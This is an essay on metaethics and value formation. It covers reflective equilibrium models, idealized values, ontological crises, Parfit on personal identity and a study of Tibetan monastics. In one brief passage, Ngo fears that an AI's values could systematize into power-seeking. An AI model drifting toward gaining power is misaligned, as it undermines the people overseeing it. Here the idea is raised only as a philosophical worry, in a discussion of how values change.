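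To show how people can learn what they already are, he imagines someone eating pork who hears about a dog whose owner keeps it in a cramped crate. They are horrified, then remember that farmers keep pigs in much the same way. Suppose they feel nothing for the pigs. They test their reactions to other animals and find that they care about whichever animals their culture favours. They now know that if they had grown up somewhere else, they might have felt nothing for the dog.

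They can then look more closely at what is happening to the pig, and perhaps their feelings will change. Even if they don't, they can put down the pork because pigs suffer. Carlsmith thinks that choice would be a way of caring about pigs, since what people choose partly determines what they value.

This is a good reason for people to look for the pattern in their feelings, but a much weaker reason to make the pattern simpler. A short summary is easier to take in, but it is false if it leaves too much out. Carlsmith himself warns against simplifying ourselves to be easier to see, and suspects that many utilitarians have a false picture of what they care about. Seeing the pattern also doesn't settle what to do about it. The pork eater could understand their feelings perfectly and still eat pork. Carlsmith admits that anti-realists find it harder than realists to explain what would be wrong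 with that.

His claim about choice also needs a qualification. The woman who is afraid of flying chooses the train every year, but her choice doesn't show whether she values avoiding planes or is giving in to a fear she would like to lose.

### One principle or many

Yudkowsky's *Fake Utility Functions* (2007) warns people who think they have found the one principle behind all human values, especially those who want to give it to a superintelligent AI. He argues that people have many separate values that nobody derived from one another, so a mother, for example, doesn't need moral philosophy to love her daughter.

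Yudkowsky describes someone who thinks only complexity is worth pursuing. When asked about a mother's love, they reply that the relationship between parent and child is complex, so an AI that wanted complexity would encourage it. Yudkowsky answers that this person is using love to justify complexity, which suggests that they really value love. Someone who valued only complexity would care about love only because it is complex, and would give it up for anything more complex. Leaving out even one value could be disastrous, for example if an AI wanted everything for people that they want for themselves except control over their own lives.

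This is a strong argument against expecting one principle to fit a person's values. It doesn't rule out smaller simplifications. It is also compatible with Yudkowsky's advice to multiply when lives are at stake, since a utility function can count every life equally and still have many other terms. The argument is weaker against the person Jack described, who knows that a simple code doesn't match their feelings and prefers it anyway.

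Even a long list of values may leave things out. *Ah Motiva 2* (2025) argues that a single human value is not one concept, one plan or one part of the brain. Someone who meets an old friend after many years may feel a warmth that soon fades, and nothing draws them back into the habits they once shared. If valuing a friend involves those habits as well as the warmth, a utility function with one term for friendship may leave out much of that value.

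Some people's values become simpler over time. Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes a process in which an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones, much as physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. For example, someone with separate worries about pollution and vanishing forests might become an environmentalist. Ngo thinks the process balances simplicity against conservatism, which means keeping the values and goals one already has. His main concern is AI, and he fears that a system that values curiosity and access to tools might come to see both as cases of gaining power. He also describes a person who values honesty but becomes a utilitarian, decides that honesty matters only for its effects, and starts lying whenever it is useful.

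A commenter asks why anyone would make such a change. If a person values honesty, loyalty and kindness, and some principle generates exactly those values, adopting it changes nothing. If it generates different values, the person loses things they care about. They could use the principle as a shortcut and check it against their original values from time to time. The commenter suspects that people who end up valuing the shortcut itself have forgotten what it was for.

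Ngo replies that separate values are often poorly defined. They don't settle what counts as lying, or what to do when honesty and kindness conflict. The commenter points out that people do choose in such conflicts, so they must be weighing the values somehow. Another commenter suggests that people can add exceptions as they go, much as chess players refine their rules and add exceptions with experience. That commenter also thinks the urge to systematise may be largely a habit of educated Westerners. Ngo agrees that the urge varies, and notes that hardly anyone tries to systematise their taste in food.

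Ngo's reply is a good reason to extend one's values to cases they don't yet cover. Suppose a woman who values both honesty and kindness has no idea what to say about a friend's bad poem. She might adopt the simplest rule that fits her other judgements, such as putting kindness first when nothing important depends on the truth. She would be using simplicity only where she had no judgement to override. Becoming a utilitarian would also give her an answer, but she would have to abandon many judgements she was already sure of, and her uncertainty about the poem is no reason to do that.

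## Whether reflection leads to one answer, and whether emotions must be its starting point

Someone whose feelings conflict could define the best rationalisation of their values as the utility function they would accept after thinking everything through. This definition answers Dai's first question only if such reflection would lead them to a single utility function.

### Reflective equilibrium

The state in which a person's principles and judgements agree is usually called reflective equilibrium. *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024) traces the method to Nelson Goodman, who used it to justify rules of inference. Goodman thought we should give up a rule if it leads to an inference we can't accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule we won't change. John Rawls later brought the method into ethics and gave it its name.

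The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that judgements express a person's moral outlook, while principles are possible ways to represent it. In Dai's project, feelings and intuitions are the judgements, and the utility function replaces the principles. Norman Daniels defended a "wide" version of the method, in which people also consider background theories. For example, a woman who feels that harmless lies about the dead are wrong could use what psychologists know about how death affects people's judgement.

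Critics have objected since the 1970s that people who start with different judgements will reach different equilibria. Even one person may reach a different equilibrium depending on the order in which they revise their views. The woman with the free Saturday prefers her grandmother to the play, the play to the food bank, and the food bank to her grandmother. Suppose she takes these feelings one at a time and never reopens a settled question. If she starts with the first two, she ranks her grandmother first and the food bank last, and has to discard the third feeling. If she starts with the last two, she ranks the play first and her grandmother last.

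### How often simulated reflection gives one answer

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into a computer model. A topic is a fixed list of sentences, with arguments linking some of them to others. A simulated person has commitments, $C$, which are the sentences they accept, and a theory, $T$, which is a consistent set of principles from the same list. The model gives every combination of the two a score:

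$$Z=\alpha_A\,A(C,T)+\alpha_S\,S(T)+\alpha_F\,F(C\mid C_0)$$

Here $A$ measures how well the commitments match what follows from the theory. $S$ measures how systematic the theory is, and it is higher when fewer principles imply more sentences. $F$ measures how faithful the person has been to their initial commitments, $C_0$. The three weights add up to 1.

The program finds the theory that scores best with the current commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. It always stops, because the score never falls and there are finitely many combinations of theory and commitments. The result is a full equilibrium if no other combination scores higher and the commitments are exactly what the theory implies.

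The examples in the paper use abstract sentences, but one of them could describe a mother with two grown children, one of whom is poor. She starts with five commitments:

- Her children should get equally expensive birthday presents.
- They should get equal shares in her will.
- The elder should get nothing extra for being the elder.
- She should pay more of the poorer one's rent.
- She should spend more time with whichever of them is ill.

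The principle "give both the same money" implies the first three, conflicts with the fourth and doesn't cover the fifth. The principle "do most for whoever needs it most" implies the last three, conflicts with equal shares in the will and doesn't cover presents, which aren't meant to meet a need.

In the run that Beisbart and colleagues describe, the program first adopts the equivalent of the principle of need, plus a separate principle about presents. It then gives up the equal shares in the will. Next it drops the separate principle, because a single principle is more systematic, and finally the commitment to equal presents, which no longer follows from anything. The mother now goes by need alone and has no view about presents. But at the first step, equal money plus a separate principle about visiting would have scored just as well. The program breaks such ties at random, and with the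 other choice she would have ended up refusing the extra rent and having no view about visiting. If she had started out opposed to paying extra rent, the only best result would have equal money as its principle.

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, ran the model on 13,000 randomly generated topics of seven sentences, with two random sets of initial commitments for each. About half of the 26,000 starting points led to at least one full equilibrium. Of those, 77 per cent led to only one, and the rest led to two or more only because the model could break ties in different ways. In the 2,444 topics where each of the two starting points led to exactly one equilibrium, both reached the same one only 27 per cent of the time.

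Reflection still narrowed the options. When Freivogel tried every possible starting point on 30 topics, about 870 led to a full equilibrium on a typical topic, but they reached only 22 different equilibria. Reflection also made people's positions more compatible. 7 per cent of the paired starting points could be combined without contradiction, compared with 31 per cent of the paired end points. But on every topic, each sentence was accepted in some equilibrium and rejected in another, so a person could end up on either side of any question, depending on where they started.

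The weights also affect how often different starting points lead to the same equilibrium. Paired starting points did so 34 per cent of the time when systematicity had a weight of 0.55, and 15 per cent of the time when it had a weight of 0.10 and faithfulness had 0.44. This doesn't show that people should care more about simplicity, because they would agree perfectly if they all ignored their feelings and adopted the same one-line theory.

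These percentages shouldn't be taken as estimates for real people, whose judgements aren't random and whose topics are much larger. Freivogel expects larger topics to produce more ties and more end points. Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested four versions of the model in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* and found that the results depended too much on the settings to support a general conclusion about how well the versions perform.

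Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulate people who meet cases one at a time, as philosophers do with thought experiments. Each person's rule consists of a central case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. When a feeling about a new case conflicts with the rule, the person can change the central case or the limit, suppress the feeling, or postpone the case. Ten people who started with different rules reached nearly ten different equilibria on average.

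Even when all ten started with the same rule, they tended to drift apart. They drifted further when they had feelings about more of the cases, because each conflict gave them another chance to choose differently. They stayed closest together when they also considered the cases in the same order, ranked the cases' features the same way and had the same habits for resolving conflicts, but they still sometimes diverged.

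The ten people never talk to each other, so when they start out alike, they can also represent ten ways that one person's reflection might go. But the model probably exaggerates how much early choices matter, because real people can reconsider cases they have already judged. Baumgaertner and Lassiter didn't allow this in the model because they wanted to ensure that everyone reached an equilibrium.

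Defining the best rationalisation as the result of reflection also doesn't answer Dai's second question. Before the program can run, someone has to decide how much weight to give systematicity, and Beisbart and colleagues don't settle whether the method, the topic or the person should determine the weights.

### Dai's case for setting emotions aside

Reflective equilibrium starts from the judgements a person already has. Dai questioned whether emotions should influence those judgements at all, writing, "I dispute the assumption that my emotions represent my values." Since people have to construct their utility functions by deliberation, Dai asked why they couldn't disown their emotions and try to work out what to value by abstract reasoning alone, falling back on nihilism if they found nothing. Dai pointed out that anti-realists seem to have no grounds for calling this method less valid than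 any other.

Dai compared morality with decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. People have instinctive ways of making decisions, but they can overrule these instincts, and an argument can persuade them to switch from one theory of rational choice to another. Similarly, Dai thought there might be no "current morality" that governs the intellect.

Jack replied that nobody can disown their emotional side, and that people who think they have, such as Kant, have probably smuggled their emotions into their abstract reasons. Jack also thought it would be silly to give up on morality just because abstract reasoning couldn't produce it. Dai answered that people who rationalise their own emotions rather than their neighbour's must first identify with those emotions, and that if they can identify with them, they should also be able to stop. Dai added that moral psychology might help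 people notice when they are smuggling emotions into their reasons.

Jack's claim is too strong, because people disown particular emotions all the time. The woman who is afraid of flying may decide that her fear is no part of what she values, since it keeps her from her sister. But that reason depends on her caring about her sister, and if she tried to disown everything she cares about, she would have no such reason left. She might still do it because she wants to be rational or hates the thought of being wrong, but then she would be keeping at least one of her feelings.

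It is also unclear what abstract reasoning could replace the emotions with. It can reveal inconsistencies, but perfectly consistent preferences can still be cruel. Nihilism wouldn't help someone who had disowned her feelings decide what to do either, so she would probably keep acting on them. Dai's method is more promising if there are moral facts that people can discover by reasoning, as they discover facts about numbers.

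### Two text files

Dai used a thought experiment to question Jack's view that the choice of method depends on a person's disposition. A superintelligent psychologist tells you about two text files. If you read one, you will set your emotions aside and reason abstractly. If you read the other, you will rationalise your emotions instead. Dai asked what your morality is under anti-realism, given that you have no fixed disposition to choose either method.

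Jack's general answer was that anti-realists shouldn't be expected to answer moral questions that they think have no factual answers. This is consistent, but it doesn't help the person decide which file to open. An anti-realist could add that the person may still have many definite views. If they hate cruelty and would still hate it after reading either file, the files don't make that part of their morality uncertain.

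Another commenter pointed out that people can also judge where their reflection would lead, and that someone who foresaw their future moral conclusions might find them abhorrent. Even if those conclusions were going to come from a random number generator, the person could still make moral judgements today. Dai asked whether there would be any fact about what a person should do if they disliked their own future conclusions. The commenter thought there would only be a psychological disposition, and that someone who found the conclusions abhorrent enough would try to avoid reaching them.

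This gives people a way to choose between the files, but it protects bad values as well as good ones. A slaveholder who learned that further reflection would lead him to free his slaves might be appalled and stop reflecting.

### The wager on realism

Dai also argued that people should assume realism even if they think it is only slightly likely to be true. If there are moral facts, people need to look for them, and if there aren't, no answer is wrong, so they lose nothing by looking. Jack compared this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because they have much to gain if God exists and little to lose if not.

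The other commenter replied that people care about more than whether they're wrong. Suppose a woman who gives a tenth of her salary to a hospice were to set her emotions aside, reason her way to the view that only knowledge has value, and give the money to an observatory instead. If anti-realism is true, she wouldn't have made a factual mistake, but some dying people would get worse care, which matters to her now.

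Let $p$ be the probability she gives to realism. Let $G$ be what she would gain by following Dai's method if realism is true, and $L$ what she would lose if it is false, both measured by her present values. The method is worth following if

$$pG>(1-p)L.$$

Dai's argument treats $L$ as zero, so any chance of realism is enough to make the method worth following. Suppose instead that $G$ is 50 and $L$ is 10. If she gives realism a 10 per cent chance, the method isn't worth following, because $0.1 \times 50 = 5$ is less than $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. At 20 per cent it is, because $0.2 \times 50 = 10$ is more than $0.8 \times 10 = 8$. To put a number on $G$, she has to decide how much she cares about acting on the moral truth, even if the truth is that pain is good.

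She can reduce $L$ by searching for moral facts without immediately acting on what she finds. The search takes only time, and she can keep giving to the hospice until she has a strong argument for stopping.

The wager also doesn't show that she should set her emotions aside and rely on abstract reasoning alone, though it can give her a reason to look for moral truth. Realists such as Beckstead treat intuitions as evidence about moral facts, and if they are right, ignoring her emotions would discard much of her evidence.

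Jack said that although no answers are wrong, some are immoral. Dai replied that there must then be a fact about which answers are moral, and that we might as well call the others incorrect. Jack denied this and said that calling an answer immoral only expresses dissatisfaction with it. The objection to the wager works on either view, since the woman can care about the hospice patients without believing that a moral fact requires her to.

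### What an ideal version of you would want

Some philosophers define what is valuable for a person as whatever an ideal version of that person would want. Such theories resemble ideal-observer theories, which define what is right as whatever a perfectly informed and impartial observer would approve of. Theories based on an ideal self let an anti-realist say that people can be mistaken about their own values. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) gives the example of Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy. The puppy is really a simple robot that feels nothing, and if Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about its happiness.

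David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone should defer to an ideal version of themselves. We trust a good clock because it tracks the time, which doesn't depend on the clock. But on these theories, an ideal person's wants make things valuable rather than tracking an independent truth about value, so it is unclear why they should count for more than anyone's actual wants. David Sobel has defended idealisation against this kind of objection. One defence is that people want things because of what they think those things are like, so more accurate information helps them respond to the things themselves, as it would have helped Alfred, who wanted a happy animal when no animal was there.

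This defence works well for factual mistakes. But Carlsmith points out that idealisation is also supposed to give a messy, conflicted person coherent values, and learning more facts may not do that. The woman with the free Saturday could know everything about her grandmother, the play and the food bank and still have circular preferences.

In the 1990s, Sobel and Connie Rosati questioned whether one person could have all the relevant information. To compare life as a nun with life as a comedian, a woman might need to know what each is like from the inside. But years of heckling could change how she responds to silence and prayer, so she might never appreciate both lives as the people who live them do. If she changed enough to take in every possible life, she might become so different that it would be unclear why her present self should defer to the person she became.

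Carlsmith imagines an extreme version of this, a descendant of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that carry out a computation no human could understand. It says the result is a bit like happiness but probably not conscious, and that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether the being has seen something precious or gone wrong. A novel that contains no false statements but reliably turns altruists into egoists can raise the same difficulty. Readers say afterwards that the book opened their eyes, but they would say so even if it had brainwashed them.

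Separating insight from brainwashing requires choosing a procedure for idealising people. Carlsmith considers basing that choice on the person's actual attitudes, but those may conflict, and the person may be wrong about which procedure to trust. Basing it on their idealised attitudes is circular, because a brainwashed person could approve of the brainwashing. Adding more checks doesn't obviously help. If ten copies of Carlsmith spent a thousand years thinking about a question, he could still ask why there weren't a hundred copies, or more time.

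Perhaps most reasonable procedures would lead to similar values. Carlsmith thinks that even if they didn't, the ideal versions of a person would probably agree about some things. Hardly any would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so the person could be fairly confident that doing so would be a mistake. A commenter on the essay describes a wager on convergence similar to Dai's wager on realism. If reflection leads everyone to the same place, people gain by deferring to it, and if it doesn't, they supposedly lose nothing. The commenter replies that this makes sense for people who are unsure what they value, but people with firm convictions could lose something they think is worth fighting for.

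Carlsmith concludes that people can't find out all their values by asking what an ideal version of themselves would want. They can treat such imagined versions as advisers, but they have to choose which ones to listen to, and by choosing, they partly create their own values. He says he doesn't have a full account of how such a choice differs from an arbitrary one, but suggests that, for one thing, unlike someone picking one of two identical tins of soup, people making this choice aren't indifferent between the options.

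## Values that refer to things that do not exist

A person can reflect carefully, settle on a utility function, and later find that it refers to things that don't exist. But not every change of ontology causes an ontological crisis. The discovery of Neptune added a planet to people's ontology, and hardly anyone had to rethink what they wanted.

Let $S$ be the set of possible states in the old ontology, $S'$ the set in the new one, and $u$ a utility function that assigns a number to every state in $S$. An agent is in an ontological crisis if its beliefs are now about states in $S'$, $u$ still expresses its values, and it has no accepted rule for using $u$ to assign numbers to the states in $S'$. The discovery of Neptune caused no crisis because the obvious rule was to ignore the extra planet and score everything as before.

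### How an ontology can be mistaken

How hard it is to find a rule depends on what was wrong with the old ontology.

- It may be too coarse. Suppose someone thinks that a creature either can feel pain or can't, and wants nobody to hurt the ones that can. They then come to believe that a human fetus develops this capacity gradually. Their utility function still works for stones and newborn babies, but it gives no number to hurting something in between.
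- Something in it may consist of other things. Parfit, in *The Unimportance of Identity*, gives the example of a copse, which is just several trees growing together. A woman who wants to keep the copse behind her house can go on wanting this after she learns that it is nothing more than the trees. Her value is undefined only in borderline cases, for instance if a storm fells most of the trees and she replants them.
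- One thing may really be several. A man with a brain disease wants to keep his memory. Psychologists distinguish memory for events from memory for skills, and people can lose one without the other. If one drug would protect his memory of his wedding and another his ability to play the piano, a utility function with a single term for memory doesn't settle which drug he should take. It lacks a rate of exchange between the two.
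- It may contain something that doesn't exist. Villagers want to protect their children from witches, but as Parfit notes, there were never any witches, only persecuted women. This value is easy to deal with, because every possible future is free of witches and the value stops affecting any choice. The believer who scored futures by whether souls were saved or lost has more trouble, since none of the possible futures now has a score.

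People can disagree about whether something they value doesn't exist or is only different from what they thought. Parfit imagines someone who first thinks that a nation is the same thing as a group of people on some territory, learns that this can't be quite right, and concludes that there are no nations. Parfit thinks nations do exist, but not separately from their citizens and land. A patriot who agrees with him can look at how the citizens are doing, but one who decides that there are no nations has to treat love of country more as the villagers should treat their fear of witches.

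### Dai on keeping the old model

Dai applied the idea to people in "Ontological Crisis in Humans", a post of 18 December 2012. The post begins with a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. The robot's utility function is defined on the everyday objects in its model of the world, such as coins. A prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The new model contains only particles, not coins, so the utility function returns an error and the robot crashes.

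Dai thinks that people are in a similar position but don't crash. In our everyday models, the basic things are the self, other people and lifeless matter, and someone's pain is like a label attached to that person. Being selfish is easy in these models because it only requires treating the thing labelled "self" differently from everything else, but physics has no such labels.

According to Dai, people mostly respond to physics by keeping their old model of the world and their old values, and using a physical formula only where it improves a prediction. A nurse, for example, may know how morphine acts on nerve cells and still think of the patient's pain as a number out of ten. She never has to decide which patterns of particles are the pain and which are the patient. Dai calls this approach "rather clever", but doubts that it would work in a future in which people have many copies of themselves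 or merge into group minds. Dai also suspects that there may be no way of translating the old values into physical terms that is principled enough to satisfy people who dislike arbitrary choices, in which case nihilism might be justified.

Some commenters saw no crisis. One said applying morality wasn't a daily struggle and asked for real examples. When Dai asked at what point a fetus can feel pain that matters morally, the commenter put its importance on a sliding scale from a ball of cells to a newborn baby. Another commenter replied that a pregnant woman may have to decide where her own fetus falls on that scale. A sliding scale without numbers leaves the translation unfinished. People can evidently live with an unfinished translation, but Dai had already claimed much the same.

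A more serious objection is that values are always connected to the world. The world produces a person's mental picture of it, and the picture produces a value judgement. These two steps together assign a value to the world, whatever it is made of. On this view, learning physics only shows people how their judgements work, and a problem arises only if they dislike what they find. Dai answered that the first step would have to work for every possible state of the world, and he could not see what process would do that.

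Dai's answer seems right. Suppose a woman wants her husband to be free of pain, and he hides his backache so well that she thinks she has what she wants. The two steps would score this state as fully satisfying her desire, although it doesn't. The commenter could call this a flaw for her to correct, but to do so in terms of physics, she would have to know which states of her husband's body are pain, which is the translation Dai was asking for.

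Another commenter thought that pain and other real but non-fundamental things are the easy case, because everything real reduces to something in physics, and that things like God, which aren't real, are much harder. Dai asked whether anyone had ever completed such a reduction, even for an apple. It would have to settle whether an apple carved from marble counts, or one in virtual reality. We can leave such questions open for apples, but not for pain if our utility function depends on it.

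A third commenter thought the problem was too many translations rather than too few. Many different new utility functions would make the robot collect coins in its owner's house as before, and they would differ only in unfamiliar situations. If this is right, we can worry less about finding no translation, but the choice of one is more likely to be arbitrary.

### Ancestors and God

In these examples, something in the new model at least resembles what the person cared about. Suppose instead that a man believes his ancestors' spirits watch over the family and that he must keep them happy. For their sake he leaves food at their graves, pays his younger cousins' school fees and refuses to sell the family orchard, but he later stops believing in spirits.

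He could drop the value and keep only what he cares about for other reasons. This fits the way he held it, since he did these things for the spirits and there aren't any. But he should be careful not to drop too much, because if he would have helped his cousins anyway, the spirits were only a pleasant justification for something he already valued.

Or he could go on doing the same things for their own sake. His behaviour and his ranking of familiar options would stay the same, except perhaps in a few cases where the belief had plainly distorted his judgement, such as leaving out good food for the spirits. But he would lose his way of deciding new cases. If a hospital offers to buy the orchard, he can no longer ask whether the spirits would mind, and wanting to keep the orchard doesn't determine how much he should give up for it.

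He would get more guidance by reinterpreting "making my ancestors happy" as honouring their memory or carrying on their work. This reading preserves his loyalty and gratitude, though he can no longer please or disappoint anyone. It also assumes that a family's memory of its dead is a good enough near-realiser, meaning that it plays most of the role he gave to the spirits.

He could also ask what his ancestors would want if they were still around. This keeps a standard outside himself, since their wishes could differ from his, and he has evidence about what his grandparents were like. But spirits who were still around would presumably want food, so he would go back to leaving it for spirits that do not exist. He should instead ask what his ancestors would want him to do *given that they are gone*. If all they wanted was to be fed, that question may have no answer.

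Someone who has lived by obeying God has the same options. One commenter on Dai's post suggested replacing "We ought to do what God wants" with what God *would* want if God existed, and thought this no more incoherent than having any other fictional character as a role model. Asking what God would want gives less guidance than asking what a grandfather would want, because the grandfather's letters and habits are evidence of what he wanted. Believers disagree about what God wants, so a former believer has to choose which God to imagine, and she will probably use values she already has to choose.

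LessWrong's reference entry on ontological crises uses loss of faith as its human example, but Dai doubted that losing faith was much of a crisis, because the believer's ontology contains gods, the self, other people and matter, and the atheist's is the special case in which the number of gods is zero. By the definition above, Dai is right about believers whose utility function already assigns numbers to worlds without God, since they have only learned which state in $S$ is actual. A believer who had never considered what would matter in a world without God may have no numbers for it.

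Even if every state has a number, losing belief in God could change a person's choices a great deal. Suppose a woman refuses to work on Sundays because God forbids it, and nothing else she values can outweigh God's displeasure. She turns down £500 for a Sunday shift and would turn down £5 million. Her preferences break the continuity axiom, since no sum of money would make up for even a tiny chance of displeasing God. Money, rest and company matter only when she chooses between options that God likes equally. When she stops believing, all options tie on God's displeasure, so money, rest and company decide every choice. If obeying God was her only value, she no longer has a reason to prefer any option to another.

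The commenter who raised this possibility thought it made loss of faith a severe crisis. Dai questioned whether anyone has such preferences, since religious people often seem to break what they take to be God's commands. Dai added that anyone who did have them might keep obeying as long as they gave God's existence any probability. Dai thought pleasing God is usually one value among many, so people who lose their faith can fall back on the rest. This is plausible, but the broken commands are weak evidence for it. Someone who works on a Sunday and feels ashamed afterwards may have given in to temptation, just as the woman who takes the train may be giving in to her fear of flying.

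### The self

Most people also care in a special way about what will happen to themselves, and Parfit argues that this concern rests on a mistaken picture. We tend to assume that the question "Will that future person be me?" always has a yes-or-no answer. That could be true if each of us were a soul, or something like one, that can't be divided and either continues or doesn't. Parfit thinks this might have been so, but that the evidence is against it.

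Parfit tests the assumption with a series of imaginary operations in which surgeons replace some proportion of a man's cells with exact duplicates. If they replace none, the man who wakes up is the same man, but if they replace all of them, many people would call him a mere replica. If the man must either survive or not in every case between, there has to be some critical set of cells whose replacement kills him, although replacing slightly fewer would not. Nobody could find out where that border was, because whoever woke up would be exactly like the original man and would believe he was that man. Parfit concludes that there is no border, and that in some cases "Will he survive?" has no answer even though we know everything that will happen.

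A utility function with one number for "I survive" and another for "I don't" is therefore too coarse. Parfit also thinks that the self is reducible, much as a nation is, and that a person's existence just consists in a body and a series of thoughts, experiences and other events. Some Buddhist texts go further and deny that persons exist at all, which would make persons more like witches than nations.

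Parfit claims that the self is reducible and argues from this that identity isn't what matters. If one fact just consists in others, he says, only those other facts can be important. Imagine a partly paralysed man whose identical twin is dying of a brain disease. Surgeons could graft the man's head onto his brother's healthy body. Some philosophers think a person is a body, so the man would die and his brother would wake up with the wrong memories. On that view, though, his death would consist only in his having a new body from the neck down, and nobody would think that so terrible if they were sure he would survive it. The person who wakes up will have the man's brain, memories and character, and will be able to walk. Parfit thinks the man should have the operation and needn't ask whether that person will be him.

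The philosopher Mark Johnston objected that this reasoning would show that nothing matters, because if physicalism is true, every fact consists in facts about particles, and no particle matters in itself. Parfit replied that by "consists in" he meant a closer relation. Anyone who knows about the trees and understands the word "copse" can work out that there is a copse. But someone who knew how every particle in a person's body moved, and understood all our concepts, still couldn't work out everything important about that person.

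*Parfitian or Buddhist Reductionism?* sets out Johnston's answer that nobody can discover what persons consist in just by thinking about the concept of a person. Parfit himself rejected souls partly for lack of evidence, such as good evidence of reincarnation. The paper accepts Johnston's answer and turns to a Buddhist view instead, on which persons are useful fictions. But Parfit said only that we could work out the facts about persons if we "had no false beliefs about what persons are". He could therefore accept that we need evidence to rule out souls, and hold that thinking about the concept is enough after that.

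Johnston's other reply bears more directly on what to do when an ontology changes. Bělohrad (2014), in *Can We Do Without a Metaphysical Theory of Personal Identity in Practice?*, explains that Johnston distinguishes two kinds of fact about persons. Facts about souls, if people had them, would add something to what exists, while ordinary facts, such as the fact that someone is my friend or will be me, add nothing. Johnston holds that concern for oneself, like concern for friends and family, only ever depended on ordinary facts. He thinks this concern is natural and reasonable unless we find a particular reason to doubt it, and that the absence of souls isn't such a reason.

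In one of Johnston's examples, a machine makes a perfect replica of an astronaut for a mission from which nobody will return. The process leaves the original slightly forgetful and confused, so the replica is psychologically closer to the person who entered the machine. If psychological connections are what matter, the astronaut should want the replica to stay at home and should go on the mission himself. Johnston thinks this is absurd. He thinks it is just as absurd for the astronaut's friends to prefer keeping the replica, because they care about their friend and a little memory loss doesn't change that.

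Bělohrad accepts that such concern is reasonable but thinks it doesn't extend to harder cases. A woman who has just learned that she has dementia may wonder whether to sign instructions about her future treatment. Telling her to care about the future patient "because it will be you" doesn't help if informed people disagree about whether it will be. In *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, Steuwer (2020) finds concern more robust. Most of us badly want to avoid Alzheimer's disease, but if we learned that someone would torture us after we had developed it, we would be as horrified as if we were going to stay well. Steuwer compares this to parents, who want their children to be successful and happy but don't stop loving them if they aren't.

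If Johnston is right, people don't need to translate a value just because they learn what its object consists of. The woman can go on caring about her copse, and the nurse about her patient's pain. But this only helps where ordinary practice already settles the question. If the paralysed man can't decide whether he would survive the operation, it doesn't help him choose whether to have it.

### Monks who deny the self

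Parfit admits that people can be convinced of a view on reflection and still feel as if it were false. In *Death and the Self* (2018), Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues tested whether feelings follow beliefs about the self. Buddhist philosophers teach that the illusion of a lasting self makes people fear death, so those who reject the illusion should be less afraid.

The study compared Tibetan monks and nuns in India with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus from around Varanasi and Americans. In one part, 520 people, 60 of them monastics, answered a questionnaire about the self. About 1,600 people, including 300 monastics, rated possible reasons for being frightened of dying within a year, such as "the loss and destruction of the self". The researchers also asked 30 Buddhist scholars how a good Buddhist ought to answer.

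A further 1,181 people, including 240 monastics, imagined that they had six months to live and could take a single dose of medicine that would give them six more. If they didn't take it, it would go to a stranger with the same disease, who would gain anything from a month to more than five years, depending on the case. The last column below shows how many would keep the medicine in every case.

| Group | Belief in an unchanging core self (1–7) | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) | Would always keep the medicine |
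|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 1.71 | 5.74 | 72% |
| Lay Tibetans | 3.11 | 3.04 | not asked |
| Bhutanese | 2.99 | 3.63 | not asked |
| Hindus | 5.38 | 3.27 | 34% |
| Americans | 5.45 | 3.11 (Christian), 3.33 (nonreligious) | 26% (Christian), 31% (nonreligious) |
| Scholars' ideal Buddhist | 1.53 | 2.23 | not asked |

The monastics denied a lasting self more firmly than any other group. All of them answered 0 when asked how similar they would be in five years, on a scale from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same), and 95 per cent said that having no lasting self helped them cope with the thought of death. Yet they feared losing the self far more than any other group did, even though their overall fear of death was similar to that of most other groups. They were also the least willing to give up the medicine.

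Nichols and colleagues suggest that the monastics still feel like the same person over time, because remembering an event gives anyone a strong sense of having been there. Their training may have removed only the belief that this self will survive death, so that death threatens the only self they feel they have. The monastics were no less likely than the other religious groups to say they believed in an afterlife, but that doesn't show they expected this self to survive. Buddhists distinguish a belief in the self that comes from doctrine, which argument can remove, from an innate one that only long meditation can remove, and none of the participants were long-term meditators.

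The study doesn't show that denying the self makes people more afraid. Monastics differ from lay people in many ways besides their beliefs, and may spend more time thinking about death. The medicine was imaginary, and some monastics may have thought their lives would do more good than a stranger's. The researchers also studied only one Buddhist tradition.

The other groups are better evidence about whether people's concern for the self depends on what they say they believe about it. Lay Tibetans tended to deny a core self and Hindus tended to affirm one, but they feared losing the self about equally. This fits Johnston's view that ordinary concern never depended on a theory of the self, though it doesn't show that the concern is justified. It also fits Dai's suggestion that people keep their old values when they adopt a new model of the world.

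A monk who wanted to express his values as a utility function would therefore have to choose whether to base it on his doctrine or on his answer about the medicine. The doctrine would give his own survival no special weight, while his answer would probably make six more months of his own life count for more than five years of a stranger's.

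## Translating a value by finding what plays the same role

People can often keep their values when they learn that the world isn't as they supposed. A nurse who discovers that pain is activity in nerve cells can still want her patients to have less of it. In the Arbital entry *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky proposes that when we find out that one thing consists of another, we should by default feel about the second as we felt about the first.

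Yudkowsky models the rule on "saving the phenomena", the requirement that a new scientific theory still fit the old observations. The theory that the Earth goes round the Sun has to explain why we see the Sun rise every morning. Similarly, he thinks we should still want people to be happy once we have a theory of what happiness consists of. He presents this as a claim about what we should do, since people sometimes react differently.

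His main example is a species that values warmth for its own sake. Its members want the world to *be* warm and wouldn't settle for feeling warm, just as we want our friends to be happy and not merely to seem so. Then their scientists prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles. The members get no pleasant sense of warmth from picturing particles bumping into each other, and some despair, concluding that there is no real heat, only particles that cause a false sensation in their nerves.

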